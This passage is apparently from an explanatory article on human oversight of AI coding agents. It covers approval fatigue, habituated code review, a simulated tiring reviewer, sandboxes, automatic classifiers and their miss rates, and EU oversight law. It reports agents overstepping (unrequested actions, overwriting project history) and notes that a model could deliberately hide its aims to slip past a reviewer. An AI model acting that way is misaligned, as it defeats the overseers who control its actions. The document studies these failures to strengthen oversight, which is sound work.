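This happened because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 148 went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of those. The results imply that the people asked to approve every action let through about 40% of the overreach, although 18 requests are very unlikely to have exhausted anyone.

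Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because Yan's measure counts it as a failure even when a user approves an unrequested action after deciding it is a good idea. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't establish why the group with rules approved more. But it is evidence against the hope that people will judge each request more carefully simply because they receive fewer.

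### Seven months of code review

The longest field record comes from pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, mostly during the first seven months of 2025, and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total. They approved 28% of the agents' work in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. Their comments on individual lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

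In the same software projects, reviewers approved 38% of human-written pull requests in January and 29% in June, so they did not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which could mean that reviewers' queues were growing, but the data don't show how long anyone spent reading.

Yu and colleagues think that habit explains the pattern better than justified trust. They reason that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. Comments are a poor measure of inspection, though, because reviewers mostly comment on problems. If the agents' code improved, a careful reviewer would find less to criticise, approve more and write less. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. A 42% approval rate is also far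 below 97%, so people seem to examine finished work much more critically than a single command.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse with each request, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calculates when this happens, using 125 actions by programming agents that were chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, so 83 count as dangerous. A language model gives each action a risk score, and the system sends every action above a chosen threshold to a reviewer and runs the rest automatically.

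The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. Beyond that:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The chance never falls below 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reaches that floor at the 65th review. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that lets the fewest dangerous ones through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when reviewing all |
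|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, reviewing 80 of the 125 actions lets through about 35 dangerous ones, and reviewing all 125 lets through about 47. The extra 45 reviews make the outcome worse because they tire the reviewer with mostly harmless actions.

Turan states that the decline was assumed, not observed in people, and the simulated reviewer never rests. Anthropic's testers provide some evidence of a real decline, but from a very different starting point, since they caught 17% and Turan's reviewer begins by catching everything. If 17% is typical, finding out why fresh reviewers miss so much matters more than choosing the best number of requests.

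The result also depends on the risk scores. Suppose the system picked its 80 actions at random, with the dangerous ones spread evenly. By the same formula, the reviewer would catch about 41% of all the dangerous actions, compared with 48% when reviewing everything, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. Cutting requests helps only if the filter removes mainly harmless ones. This should be easier in ordinary use, where nearly all actions are harmless, than in a set where two-thirds are dangerous.

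Turan also reports that three reviewers, all played by one language model, disagreed about which actions were risky. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. This illustrates how much a label can depend on tolerance for risk, but it doesn't measure how much human reviewers would disagree.

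### Ways to reduce the load

A sandbox eliminates most permission requests. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut them by 84% in internal use, and in OpenAI's illustration 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. Fatigue also doesn't weaken a sandbox's limits, as it can weaken human review. Anthropic treats limiting what an agent can reach as a separate approach from supervising it, because any probabilistic filter will miss something. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new task, and work that needs the network or the rest of the computer has to happen outside it. An agent can still ruin the files it is allowed to edit, and users who find the limits annoying may switch to a mode without them.

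Automatic review handles the actions that remain. In OpenAI's illustration, a second agent reviewed the 720 requests, approved 713 and refused seven. The working agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic had an outside group, Apollo Research, attack auto mode with synthetic cases. The classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

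These are developers' figures for their own products, which may do much worse when instructions are ambiguous. Anthropic found that its classifier usually recognised the danger in the actions it missed but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's second-hand account of an outside test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios. Some of the risky actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did. If the account is accurate, the 17% miss rate in Anthropic's own sample is a poor estimate of the rate for vague requests.

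Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, which could make a harmful request look harmless. Automatic review also leaves the person with only the difficult requests and little practice at judging them, as Bainbridge said of automation generally. Automatically approved requests, like alarms suppressed in a control room, could have shown the person what was happening, so the system should at least keep them in a readable log.

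Developers of automatic reviewers also have to judge how many false flags people will tolerate. When OpenAI built one to look for faults in code, it accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults so that a larger share of its flags would be correct. It reasoned that people would bypass a tool that raised too many false flags, and the tool would then find no faults.

Sampling gives the reviewer a manageable number of actions to read closely after they have run, but it misses most rare harms. If 100 actions in a million are dangerous, a 1% sample contains 10,000 actions and probably one of the dangerous ones, which has already happened. Sampling is better for estimating how often an agent misbehaves, but even that takes a large sample. A reviewer who reads 300 actions and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident only that fewer than 1% are harmful.

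A sample should also consist of whole tasks, since faults can start long before they show. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. A language model made these judgements, although the researchers compared the error locations with human labels where they had them. A person who reads an entire run might find such evidence, but reading it takes much longer than a minute.

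Adding reviewers shortens the queue and gives each reviewer fewer requests. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals, but a new reviewer has to learn what the agent is working on. If the problem is that people expect every request to be harmless, adding reviewers will not solve it. If each reviewer independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 16 people would have to check each command to match auto mode's 89%. Since people tend to miss the same things, the actual number would be higher.

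### When the damage is permanent

Asking a person about every action can seem the only responsible policy, because some actions, such as deleting a production database, do far more harm than taking a minute of somebody's time. Turan's cost table reflects this view by assigning 50 units to running an action that the system should have blocked, 5 to running one that needed approval, and 1 to an unnecessary request. With these values, sending almost all of the 125 difficult actions to a person gives the lowest total, because the filter can't reliably tell which ones are safe.

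The time needed to stop a dangerous action by reviewing every action depends on how many of the dangerous ones reviewers catch. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and each review takes a minute. If reviewers catch every dangerous action, they spend about 167 hours for each one they stop, which a company might willingly pay for. If they catch 13.6%, they spend about 1,225 hours for each one they stop, and more than six in seven still go through. The argument for reviewing everything is therefore strongest where reviewers are good at catching dangerous actions, and nobody has shown that they stay good over thousands of requests.

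A company can keep most of the benefit of human approval by requiring it only for a short list of irreversible actions, such as deleting production data or paying money to a new account, and making those requests look different from all others. HSE proposed much the same for safety-critical alarms after Milford Haven. There would be few enough requests for a person to read each one, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people will refuse when they are paying attention. Anthropic is confident in auto mode but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also designs the classifier never to approve sending secrets to outside services, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

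The list will be incomplete, and an agent may combine permitted actions into something irreversible. So the last protection should work even if a person approves a harmful action. Backups make many otherwise permanent losses temporary, and an agent that has no password for the production database can't delete it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the summary by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to trust the system, interpret its output, intervene, and disregard or reverse what it has produced. High-risk uses include hiring and critical infrastructure, so these duties would not usually cover an agent that helps a programmer,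 but they might cover the same agent if a company used it to sort job applications.

The duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions a person may face in an hour or set a minimum time for each. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them. They think the task is harder than it looks because the person approving an agent's actions is usually trying to get their own work done at the same time, and because long use of automation weakens the skills needed for checking. American pipeline rules also set no numerical limits, but they require companies to give controllers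 enough time.

A single limit on the request rate would be hard to justify while handling times remain unpublished and probably vary from seconds to many minutes. It is easier to test how effective reviewers are. A company can insert harmless imitations of dangerous requests into their ordinary work, as Anthropic's vendor did, and count how many they refuse at different request rates.
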